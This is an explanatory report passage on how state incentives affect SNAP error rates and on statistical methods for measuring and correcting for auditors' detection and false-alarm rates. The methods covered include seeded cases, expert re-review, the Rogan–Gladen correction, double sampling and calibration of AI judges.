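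| Error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | None at first, because payment is delayed | 6, and Washington, D.C. |

This leaves 35 states at risk of having to pay, though they can use their 2026 rate for the first year if it is lower. Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, reports that congressional negotiators unveiled a bill on 6 December 2026 that would postpone the payments until fiscal year 2030. Congress had not yet passed it.

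The national error rate for 2025 was 10.62% (Henderson, 2026, *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*), nearly three times the rate published for 2014. Stricter reviews may explain part of the increase, but the definition of an error also changed. According to FRAC, USDA decided in 2022 to count certain paperwork faults as errors even if the household had received the right amount.

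Under the new scale, a state could save millions of dollars by removing a few error findings. Suppose a state reviews 1,000 cases that each receive $300 a month, and finds errors worth $24,600, a rate of 8.2%. Removing five $150 errors would lower the rate to 7.95% and, if federal reviewers did not notice, halve the state's share of benefit costs. Missouri's residents received about $1.5 billion in SNAP benefits in 2024, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). A state of that size would save $75 million a year, or $15 million for each error removed.

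A state therefore has an incentive to question findings of error but not clean results, because a second look at a clean case can only raise its error rate. Appeals have the same imbalance, since a state can contest a federal reviewer's disagreement and take it to an arbitrator but gains nothing by pointing out an error the reviewer missed.

Sampling error strengthens the incentive. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that a typical state's 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of the middle bands. A few findings could therefore change what many states owe. The older penalties, which remain in force, allow for this uncertainty by using the lower end of the interval, but the 2025 law uses the estimate itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026) noted in October that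 USDA had not issued regulations or guidance on how cost-sharing would work.

The incentive can also reverse. Under the 2025 law, a state with an error rate of 13% faces the highest charge, while one at 13.4% in fiscal year 2025 or 2026 gets a delay. A state just below the cutoff for a delay would benefit from finding more errors, so it would have a reason to re-examine the cases in which it found no error and not those in which it did. There is no evidence that any state has done so.

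## Measuring how accurate the auditors are

The Inspector General could judge the federal SNAP reviewers only by re-examining a sample of their cases. Any organisation that wants to know its auditors' detection and false-alarm rates likewise needs a calibration sample, a set of cases whose answers it has good reason to trust. It can plant such cases in the auditors' work or have experts re-review part of the audit. Two other methods don't need trusted answers, but they depend on stronger assumptions or measure something else.

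| Method | Procedure | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Mix cases with known answers into the auditor's normal work and count the mistakes | The seeds are as hard as real cases, and the auditor treats them the same way | Seeds are too easy, recognisable or frequent |
| Expert re-review | Have an expert decide a random part of the audit sample afresh | The expert is right | The expert's mistakes count against the auditor |
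| Repeat review | Have the same auditor label the same cases again later | The auditor has forgotten the first labels | A repeated mistake looks like accuracy |
| Statistical model | Have several auditors label the same cases and infer each one's rates from the pattern | The auditors err independently | Shared mistakes pass for right answers |

### Seeded cases

Census offices used the term "master set" for a collection of cases with known answers. Lyberg writes that an office can use one to test new coders, decide who needs more training, check later whether a coder's work is getting worse, and discover categories that nobody has defined clearly. The material can come from current production, a pilot survey or an earlier study. An earlier study is the most practical source, but an office can't use old material to control the quality of current production directly. Statistics Sweden built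 a master set for its 1970 census and found that it worked best as teaching material, so coders spent two weeks on it before they started production work.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version used in airports, called Threat Image Projection. The software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls below a set standard must retrain.

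*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a similar method in radiology. The researchers slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, and half came from women who showed no sign of it for at least two more years. The researchers invented names and patient numbers but kept the real years of birth. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The researchers suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine quality checks, although setting it up for the study took a lot of improvised work.

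The cancer cases included mammograms that radiologists had cleared one or two years before a screen found the cancer. Including such missed cases matters for audits because the easiest seeds to obtain are the system's known errors. Somebody has already caught those, so they are probably easier to spot than undiscovered errors, and an auditor's score on them would overstate the detection rate.

### Detection when errors are rare

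Evans and colleagues wanted to know whether radiologists miss more cancers because cancer is rare. In the clinic, where about 1% of cases showed cancer even with the planted ones, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, but one might expect them to take more care with apparently real patients.

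In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew attention to this effect with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate increased fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. It adds that people sometimes get into the habit of answering "absent" and do so too quickly.

Many experiments have since repeated the finding. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently change. In an audit, needing more evidence would lower both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Experience did not clearly protect professionals from the effect. The researchers may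 have overestimated the average effect, though, because small studies reported the biggest shifts and they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

The effect was also larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Auditors seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be smaller in audits than in the laboratory. Without feedback, it can reverse. Caruso and colleagues cite classification experiments in which people who saw fewer examples of a category began to count borderline cases as part of it.

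*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that people became less accurate on the common class, whereas they usually become less accurate on the rare one. In the study, 226 people sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, without feedback. They classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. An exploratory analysis suggests that a long run of identical answers made people doubt themselves and switch answers. If the smooth galaxies represented correct decisions, the false-alarm rate would have risen from 28% to 38%.

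It is therefore hard to predict which way an auditor's rates will move in a real audit, but rates measured on a test set full of errors are a poor guide. Suppose an auditor catches 88% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions on a test set in which half the decisions are wrong. In the real audit, where errors are rare, the same auditor catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%. If the system's true error rate is 2%, the auditor will record about 24 findings per 1,000 decisions. An organisation that trusted the test-set rates would expect 20 findings from a flawless system and 37 from one with a 2% error rate, so it would estimate the system's error rate at only about 0.4%.

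All these experiments tested people. An AI auditor that receives each case in a separate request has no information about how rare errors have been, unless the prompt includes it. Its score on a test set can still overstate its accuracy if the errors there are easier to detect than real ones.

### How seeds change the auditor's work

Seeds can alter the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images were seeds. Participants received feedback on these, and their answers to them determined the prizes. In the other images, 20% of the cells were always cancerous, while the share of seeds showing cancerous cells was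 either 20% or 50%. The researchers had some participants answer yes or no and others estimate a probability.

When 20% of the seeds showed cancerous cells, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When 50% of the seeds did, participants missed fewer and raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered, although the real work was the same. An organisation that measures its auditors' error rates with one mix of seeds can't assume that those rates will hold with another mix, or with no seeds.

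The content of the seeds matters too. Becker and colleagues had students look for a T or an O among similar shapes, with each letter appearing in 10% of the displays. They scattered 50 extra displays, followed by feedback, through the task. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary displays but no more of the other. In a related experiment that tracked eye movements, students looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently seeded letter. Letters on a screen are much simpler than benefit files, but seeds that mostly contain arithmetic slips could plausibly draw auditors' attention to the arithmetic. The auditors would then score well on the seeds while still missing errors caused by misread rules.

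Some organisations may want this effect because it helps people find rare errors. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

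Seeds used for measurement should be rare and varied, and the auditor should get no feedback that reveals them. Adding 20 wrong decisions to an audit sample of 1,000 that already contains 20 would raise the share of errors from 2% to 3.9%. Spreading them over several months, as Evans and colleagues did, is better. The organisation also needs seeds in which the system's decision was correct, to measure false alarms and to keep auditors from learning that a familiar-looking case is always wrong. It should retire seeds before auditors start to remember them.

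### Expert re-review

Expert re-review avoids the problem of artificial cases. After the auditors have done their usual work, the organisation randomly selects part of the audit sample, and an expert decides those cases without seeing anyone's labels. Because the auditors don't know which cases the expert will check, their mistakes reflect ordinary working conditions, including the rarity of errors.

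An expert used to check auditors can also be wrong. Even the coders who set the "true" codes for the evaluation of the 1970 Swedish census contradicted themselves. Improving the instructions may help more than finding more skilled people. Lyberg cites an evaluation of the Swedish Labour Force Survey that attributed only about 24% of industry coding errors entirely to the coder. Most errors arose from the code itself or the aids for applying it, so an expert who relies on the same materials can make the same mistakes.

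Even a small expert error rate can badly distort the estimated detection rate. Suppose an expert re-reviews the invented sample of 1,000 decisions and identifies all 20 errors, but also wrongly rejects 1% of the 980 correct decisions. The expert's list contains about 30 decisions, of which about 10 are actually correct. The blind auditor flagged 16 of the 20 real errors and, if the two make mistakes independently, almost none of the other 10. The auditor's detection rate therefore appears to be 54%, when it is 80%. The estimated false-alarm rate stays close to the true 1%, because ten mislabelled cases are a small share of nearly a thousand.

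If the expert and the auditor share a misreading, the bias is in the opposite direction. The calculation omits the errors they both overlook, so the auditor seems more accurate than they are.

An organisation can reduce the expert's random mistakes by having two experts decide every case independently and a third settle their differences. It should not seek a second opinion only where the expert and the auditor disagree, since that would favour the auditor. Where possible, it should use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the file, as Evans and colleagues did with biopsies and later screens. For a benefit decision, this might be a tax record that arrived afterwards, provided the audit counts a decision as wrong even if the system lacked that information.

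### Repeat review by the same auditor

Auditors can be checked without an expert by having them repeat some cases. Statistics Sweden calculated the share of cases that a coder coded differently the second time. This share measures consistency, which is easy to mistake for accuracy.

Suppose two auditors each have an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The first makes only random slips, independently on each label, and changes about 26 labels on a second pass through the 1,000 decisions. The second misapplies the same rules every time, so this auditor misses the same four errors, flags the same 10 correct decisions, and changes no labels. A consistency check would rate the second auditor as perfect, even though the two are equally accurate.

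A repeat review can show that an auditor is careless, but it can't show that a consistent auditor is right. If a decision is clearly either correct or wrong and the auditor labels it differently the second time, one of the two labels must be wrong. The auditor's average error rate over the two attempts is therefore at least half the share of labels that changed. An auditor who changes 10% of labels is wrong at least 5% of the time, and possibly much more often.

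The gap between the two attempts has to be long enough for the auditor to forget the cases. An AI auditor without access to its earlier answers needs no such gap, but it may repeat the same mistake on every run.

### Models without trusted answers

When several auditors have labelled the same cases, a statistical model can estimate their accuracy and the true error rate together, although nobody knows which labels are right. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an influential version in 1979. In outline, it works like this:

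1. Take the majority's label on each decision as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each auditor's detection and false-alarm rates against that guess.
3. Recalculate the probability that each decision is wrong, giving more weight to the auditors who now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

With at least three auditors, the labels contain enough information to estimate each auditor's accuracy. Three auditors who each label a decision "correct" or "wrong" can produce eight patterns of labels. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: two rates for each auditor and the true error rate. Two auditors produce only three independent shares for five unknowns.

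In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate error rates with only two auditors. Their method needs two groups of cases with different true error rates, such as simple and complex claims. The shares of cases with each combination of verdicts then provide six independent figures for estimating six unknowns, which are the two groups' true error rates and each auditor's detection and false-alarm rates. The method assumes that each auditor's rates are the same in both groups, which is doubtful if complex claims are harder to check or if auditors become less alert when errors are rare.

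Both methods, in their basic form, assume that the auditors' mistakes are independent of one another, given the correct answer. If they aren't, the model treats whatever the auditors agree on as correct. In the earlier example, where the auditors share the misreading behind 8 of the system's 20 errors, the model will estimate about 12 errors and a detection rate of 95% instead of the true 57%. If the auditors all flag the same correct decisions, the model will count those as errors by the system.

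People can make the same mistakes when what they are looking for is rare. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. When most people are wrong about a case, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a model that starts from the majority's labels begins with the wrong answer for that case.

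AI auditors are also unlikely to satisfy the assumption. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 research papers. Criticisms by two different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. Some of that overlap is harmless, because two reviewers can both notice a real flaw. But the AI reviewers had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share, such as losing track of material spread over several files.

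Statistical models can allow for related mistakes among auditors, but the analyst has to choose how the mistakes are related. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about this relationship fitted the data well but gave different accuracies, so a good fit does not show that the estimates are correct. Some models add outside information about the auditors' accuracy, which helps only if that information is sound. An organisation that uses these models should have experts check a random set of cases, including some on which all the auditors agreed.

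### How many cases a reliable estimate needs

Only wrong decisions provide information about an auditor's detection rate. If 2% of decisions are wrong, an expert who re-reviews 1,000 random decisions will find about 20 wrong ones. An auditor with a true detection rate of 80% would catch about 16 of those 20, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. The organisation could hardly distinguish a mediocre auditor from an excellent one with a range that wide.

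The table shows how slowly the margins shrink, assuming an infallible expert, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Random decisions re-reviewed | Real errors among them | Margin on the detection rate | Margin on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 20 | ±18 points | ±0.6 points |
| 3,100 | about 62 | ±10 points | ±0.4 points |
| 12,300 | about 246 | ±5 points | ±0.2 points |

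The false-alarm rate looks much better measured than the detection rate, but its uncertainty has a larger effect on the measured error rate. At a true error rate of 2%, misjudging the detection rate by 18 points changes the expected measured error rate by less than 0.4 points, while misjudging the false-alarm rate by 0.6 points changes it by about 0.6. An organisation that uses its calibration sample to correct an error rate should therefore not spend all its effort on finding more wrong decisions for the sample. The detection rate matters more if the organisation wants to know how many errors its auditors miss.

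Planting known wrong decisions among the cases takes less work than collecting real ones. Adding 20 a month would provide 240 in a year, enough to estimate an auditor's miss rate to within about five points, but only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and the auditor's performance stays the same all year. Measuring auditors individually takes far more planted cases. Each radiologist in the study by Evans and colleagues saw only about eight, so the researchers treated all 14 radiologists as a single observer. Even then, the margin on the 30% miss rate was about 13 points either way.

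### Separate rates for different cases and designs

An average detection rate applies only to the mix of errors that produced it. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of slips, such as a wrong digit, and 30% of misread rules. If 80% of the errors in the calibration sample are slips, the overall detection rate is 78%. If an update removes enough slips that they make up only half of the remaining errors, the overall rate falls to 60%, although the auditor hasn't changed. Beck and colleagues found a gap between detection rates for altered digits and errors of interpretation that was nearly as wide as the one between slips and misread rules in this example.

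Auditors may be more likely to miss rare types of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a system with a 2% error rate may make any one kind of mistake only once in several thousand decisions, and an auditor's average detection rate is a poor guide to whether they would catch it.

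Blind and open review also need separate calibration. In the invented example, the blind auditor catches 80% of errors and the open auditor 50%, and they could be the same person. Seeds for measuring open review have to show the system's decision as it would normally appear, with any explanation that comes with it. A wrong decision made up by staff may look less convincing than one the system produced, and so be easier to catch.

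Dividing the calibration sample leaves fewer errors in each part. If the 20 errors from 1,000 re-reviews split evenly between two types of case, the margin of error for each type grows to about 25 percentage points. An organisation should therefore choose in advance a few groups that it has reason to expect will have different rates, and collect enough wrong and correct decisions for each.

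## Correcting the estimated error rate for auditor error

An organisation that knows its auditor's detection and false-alarm rates can use them to estimate the true error rate from the measured one. An organisation can also have an expert re-review part of the audit sample and use the results to adjust the estimated error rate for the whole sample. Either method can remove the bias on average, but both add uncertainty to the estimate.

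### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction rearranges the measured-rate equation:

1. measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)
2. measured rate = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate
3. true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The second line shows why this works. An auditor of a flawless system would still record findings at the false-alarm rate. Each percentage point of true error raises the measured rate by the gap between the auditor's two rates, which is 0.79 points for the invented blind auditor. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing by the gap, reverses both effects.

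Before rounding, the blind audit of 1,000 decisions measured 2.58% and the open audit 1.196%. Both corrections give the true rate:

- Blind: (2.58% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 2.0%
- Open: (1.196% − 0.2%) ÷ (50% − 0.2%) = 2.0%

Epidemiologists name the formula after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, whose paper *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave the adjustment. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the formula fails if the two rates are equal. An auditor who flags correct decisions as often as wrong ones produces the same measured rate whatever the system's true error rate is, so the labels contain no information about it.

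A change in the error rate is easier to correct than the rate itself. If the auditor's rates stay the same, the false-alarm rate cancels when one corrected figure is subtracted from another, so the change in the true rate is the change in the measured rate divided by the gap. For example, if the blind auditor's figure falls from 2.58% to 1.79%, the measured change is 0.79 percentage points. The gap is also 0.79, so the true rate has fallen by one percentage point. An organisation that only wants to know whether its system is improving therefore needs only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, provided that rate is stable.

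### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Rogan and Gladen also gave a formula for the variance, the square of the standard error. Edwards and colleagues present two versions, one for auditor rates known exactly and one for rates estimated from a calibration sample. Write *m* for the measured rate, *t* for the corrected rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The audit covers *n* decisions, and the calibration sample contains *w* decisions known to be wrong and *c* known to be correct. Then:

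variance = [ m(1 − m)/n + t² × d(1 − d)/w + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/c ] ÷ (d − f)²

The first term in the brackets comes from the random choice of decisions to audit. The other two come from estimating the detection and false-alarm rates, and are zero if those rates are known. Dividing by the squared gap increases all three terms.

For the blind audit, the uncorrected rate has a standard error of 0.50 percentage points. If the auditor rates are known exactly, correction increases the standard error to 0.50 ÷ 0.79, or 0.63 points. If the organisation estimated those rates from 50 known errors and 500 known-correct decisions, the standard error is 0.85 points.

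| Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 decisions in the audit sample | 55% |
| The false-alarm rate, from 500 correct decisions | 42% |
| The detection rate, from 50 wrong decisions | 3% |

The false-alarm rate contributes about 94% of the added variance, even though the organisation knows it much more precisely than the detection rate. Each rate's variance is multiplied by the squared share of decisions the rate applies to, which is 0.98² for the false-alarm rate (correct decisions) and 0.02² for the detection rate (wrong decisions). Doubling the 50 known errors would leave the standard error at 0.85, but doubling the 500 correct decisions would reduce it to 0.76.

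A larger audit sample can reduce the standard error only so far. With 100,000 audited decisions and the same calibration sample, it would still be 0.57 points.

Edwards and colleagues' worked example shows that a corrected estimate can depend heavily on a few calibration cases. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study of the test, one of 32 people without HIV tested positive, so the correction used a false-alarm rate of about 3%. This lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%.

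The variance formula can also be badly misleading when the calibration sample contains no false alarms. An open auditor with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% has about a 37% chance of flagging none of 500 correct decisions. The organisation would then enter a false-alarm rate of zero, get a corrected rate of 2.4%, and calculate that the false-alarm rate adds no uncertainty. But zero out of 500 is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 0.6%, which would give a corrected rate of 1.2%. Repeatedly resampling the data, a common alternative to the formula, doesn't help, because if the original sample has no false alarms, the resamples won't either. The organisation needs an interval that allows for a false-alarm rate above zero even when the sample contains no false alarms.

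### Re-reviewing part of the audit sample

In double sampling, a fallible auditor labels the whole sample and an expert re-reviews part of it. Evans, Guttman and colleagues credit Tenenbein with proposing this method in 1970. Bross had shown in 1954 that correcting the bias requires knowing how often the auditor misses errors and how often the auditor raises false alarms. The expert's review provides both rates if the expert is infallible. *Double Checking for Two Error Types* (Raats and Moors, 2000) applies the method to auditors who check recorded values and allows for both kinds of mistake. Earlier work by Moors and others had allowed only for missed errors.

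The calculation does not need the auditor's two rates as separate inputs:

true rate = share labelled wrong × proportion of those the expert finds wrong + share labelled correct × proportion of those the expert finds wrong

The infallible adjudicator used double sampling, checking all 26 of the blind auditor's findings and a random 200 of the 974 cleared decisions. The estimated error rate under this design averages 2%, but it stays at 1.6% in the roughly 40% of audits where the 200 include none of the four errors the auditor missed.

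Finding no misses is weak evidence that there are none. At the usual 95% level, the result is compatible with as many as 12 misses among the 974, so up to 2.8% of the sampled decisions could be wrong. An organisation that reported 1.6% with no allowance for unseen misses would again be publishing the result of one-sided adjudication.

The expert can re-review a random subset of the sample, or a fixed number of findings and a fixed number of cleared decisions. *A General Model for Repeated Audit Controls Using Monotone Subsampling* shows that the likelihood calculation is the same for both designs. Their precision can differ greatly, though, because with a random subset the expert spends nearly all the time on cleared decisions.

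The system's own confidence scores can help to choose which cleared decisions to check, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouping the answers by the model's reported confidence. With 200 answers checked, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its share of the answers, compared with about 2.8 points for a simple random sample. Giving every group the same number of checks raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into one or two groups, which then received too few checks.

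Double sampling depends heavily on the expert. The official SNAP error rate is based on a version of this design, which failed because federal reviewers accepted nearly all of the states' decisions.

### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers who use AI models to grade other AI models have arrived at a similar method, called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the measured rate and subtracts the auditor's average bias, estimated from a random part of the sample that an expert has re-reviewed:

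true rate = measured rate − (false alarms − misses) ÷ number of decisions re-reviewed

Suppose the expert re-reviews a random 500 of the 1,000 decisions and finds that the blind auditor raised five false alarms and missed two errors. The adjustment is (5 − 2) ÷ 500, or 0.6 percentage points, which brings the measured 2.6% down to 2.0%.

A tuned version, called PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the auditor. It takes the expert's error rate in the re-reviewed part and adds a fraction of the difference between the auditor's measured rates in the whole sample and in that part. A fraction of one gives the plain method, and zero leaves out the auditor's labels. For the blind auditor, the best fraction is about 0.6. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples with yes/no labels, the tuned version is exactly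 as precise as maximum likelihood, the older statistical method behind double sampling. For an ordinary audit, prediction-powered inference is therefore largely a new way to get an estimate that survey statisticians already had. It offers more when the auditor gives scores instead of yes/no labels.

### Which method is more precise

Chen and colleagues also prove that when the calibration cases are a random part of the sample, even plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the auditor is perfect. The figures in the table come from applying standard large-sample formulas to the blind audit, assuming the expert is infallible and has time for 226 reviews.

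| Use of the expert's 226 reviews | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Random decisions, ignoring the auditor | 0.93 |
| Random decisions, Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.95 |
| Random decisions, plain prediction-powered inference | 0.82 |
| Random decisions, tuned version or double sampling | 0.74 |
| All 26 findings and 200 cleared decisions, double sampling | 0.59 |

The figures for random decisions are rough because 226 random decisions contain only four or five errors. Still, the Rogan–Gladen correction does no better here than discarding all 1,000 audit labels. Re-reviewing every finding does best because most of the uncertainty is in the findings, 62% of which are real errors, compared with 0.4% of cleared decisions.

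The plain method can do worse than ignoring the auditor. As a rule of thumb, it helps only if the auditor makes fewer mistakes than the system does. The blind auditor mislabels 1.4% of decisions and the system gets 2% wrong, so the labels are useful. With an auditor who mislabels 5%, the standard error would be 1.35 points, compared with 0.93 from the expert alone. The tuned version would give that auditor less weight and reduce the standard error to 0.84. Choi and colleagues caution that estimating the best weight from few labels can add a lot of uncertainty.

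Chen and colleagues tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI models' answers and pick the better one. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. They used people's votes on a random 10% of the comparisons for calibration, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

The judges' uncorrected verdicts were unreliable, and for some pairings the 90% confidence interval never contained the true figure. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they ruled out few possible values. The tuned method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

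The judges contributed very little to that result. With 414 to 494 comparisons per pairing, the calibration sample held 41 to 49 human votes. By the usual formula, those votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. Both judges were weak, with a gap of only 14 to 46 percentage points between their two rates. The study is good evidence against applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to a weak judge with a small calibration sample, but it does not show that the judges saved any human work.

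One practical advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that an organisation can reuse its calibration sample, whereas prediction-powered inference and double sampling need an expert to re-review part of every new audit. If the auditor's rates stay the same, pooling a year of monthly calibration samples, each with 50 known errors and 500 correct decisions, would reduce a single audit's standard error to 0.66 points, close to the 0.63 points expected if the rates were known exactly.

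An organisation can also combine the two sources. If it knew the auditor's rates exactly and also had an expert review 226 random decisions, the standard error would be 0.57 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct outside knowledge of the rates always makes the estimate more precise if the auditor is informative, but that wrong values cause a bias that more data can't remove. The gain in precision can outweigh this bias only when the sample is small.

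Their own method is a compromise that estimates the failure rate and the judge's two rates together, but keeps the judge's rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A version with separate rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The method sets the ranges from the same labels it then analyses, and the theory doesn't cover that reuse.

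### Why AI auditors rarely saved human labels

Choi and colleagues asked when an AI auditor reduces the number of answers that people have to check. People can check a random sample of a model's answers to estimate its accuracy directly, or they can check answers to calibrate an AI auditor, which then labels everything. The study compared how many human labels the two approaches need for the same precision. Eight models audited one another on MMLU-Pro, which made 56 pairs of auditor and audited model.

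Calibrating the auditor took fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs. In the best case, GPT-5.5 auditing Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 31% fewer. With Claude Sonnet 5 auditing GPT-5.5, it took four times as many, although Claude labelled 84% of the answers correctly. On a test with images, it didn't take fewer labels for any pair.

The main reason is that most of the AI auditors accepted nearly all correct answers but also many wrong ones, so the gap between those two acceptance rates was small. On the image questions, GPT-5.5 had a gap of 44 percentage points over all the answers it audited. The correction divides by this gap, and dividing by 0.44 more than doubles every error in the calibration. A person who checks a random answer learns directly whether it is right, whereas a calibration label only improves the estimate of the auditor's rates, and the division still magnifies any error left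 in that estimate.

At a true error rate of 2%, the same formula implies that the blind auditor in the invented audits would save about 9% of the expert's labels. An auditor who is right 95% of the time would require three times as many labels as having the expert check random decisions directly. The open auditor would save about 40%, even though it misses half the errors, because it raises so few false alarms.

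Even these comparisons overstate the auditor's usefulness, because they assume that audit labels are free and unlimited and that enough decisions are already known to be right or wrong. Finding 50 wrong decisions at a 2% error rate means checking about 2,500 decisions. Choi and colleagues included the price of running the models and calculated how much a human label would have to cost before each of the six successful pairs saved money. These thresholds ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 per label and depend on October 2026 prices.

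The comparison covers only the Rogan–Gladen approach and leaves out other reasons for using an AI auditor, such as speed or the chance to find individual errors. But an organisation that already pays experts to calibrate an AI auditor should check whether those experts could estimate the error rate better without it.

### When the auditor's rates come from different cases

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the auditor's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the audit sample as on the calibration sample. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of suitable information about these rates is perhaps the largest barrier to using the method.

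Mistakes about the false-alarm rate matter most when wrong decisions are rare. Shen and colleagues show that a small mistake in the false-alarm rate has a larger effect than an equal mistake in the detection rate by a factor equal to the ratio of correct to wrong decisions. At a 2% error rate, a one-point mistake in the false-alarm rate therefore shifts the corrected rate about 49 times as much as a one-point mistake in the detection rate. Understating the blind auditor's detection rate by five points, at 75% instead of 80%, gives a corrected rate of 2.1%, while overstating the false-alarm rate by half a point gives 1.4%.

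A large enough change in the detection rate still matters. Suppose a system update leaves the true error rate at 2% but makes the errors harder to spot, so that the blind auditor catches only 60% of them. The measured rate falls to 2.2%. An organisation that still assumed a detection rate of 80% would report a corrected rate of 1.5% and conclude that the update had removed a quarter of the errors.

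Correcting for auditor error with the auditor's average rates can give the right overall error rate but the wrong rate for every group. Suppose a benefit system gets 2% of both simple and complex claims wrong, and complex claims make up a fifth of the total. The auditor catches 80% of errors in both groups, but wrongly flags 0.5% of correct simple decisions and 3% of correct complex ones, an average of 1%. Using that average, the organisation would calculate a corrected error rate of 1.4% for simple claims and 4.5% for complex ones. The overall rate would be correct at 2.0%, but the system would appear to get complex claims wrong about three times as often as simple ones. Edwards and colleagues address this by estimating the auditor's rates separately in each group, which requires a larger calibration sample.

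### Errors concentrated in heavily weighted cases

Some audits give certain decisions more weight than others, based on, for example, the money paid or the number of people who saw a post. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, which estimates each day what share of all views went to content that breaks a policy. The system samples posts with many views or high risk scores more often, has a language model label the sampled posts, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

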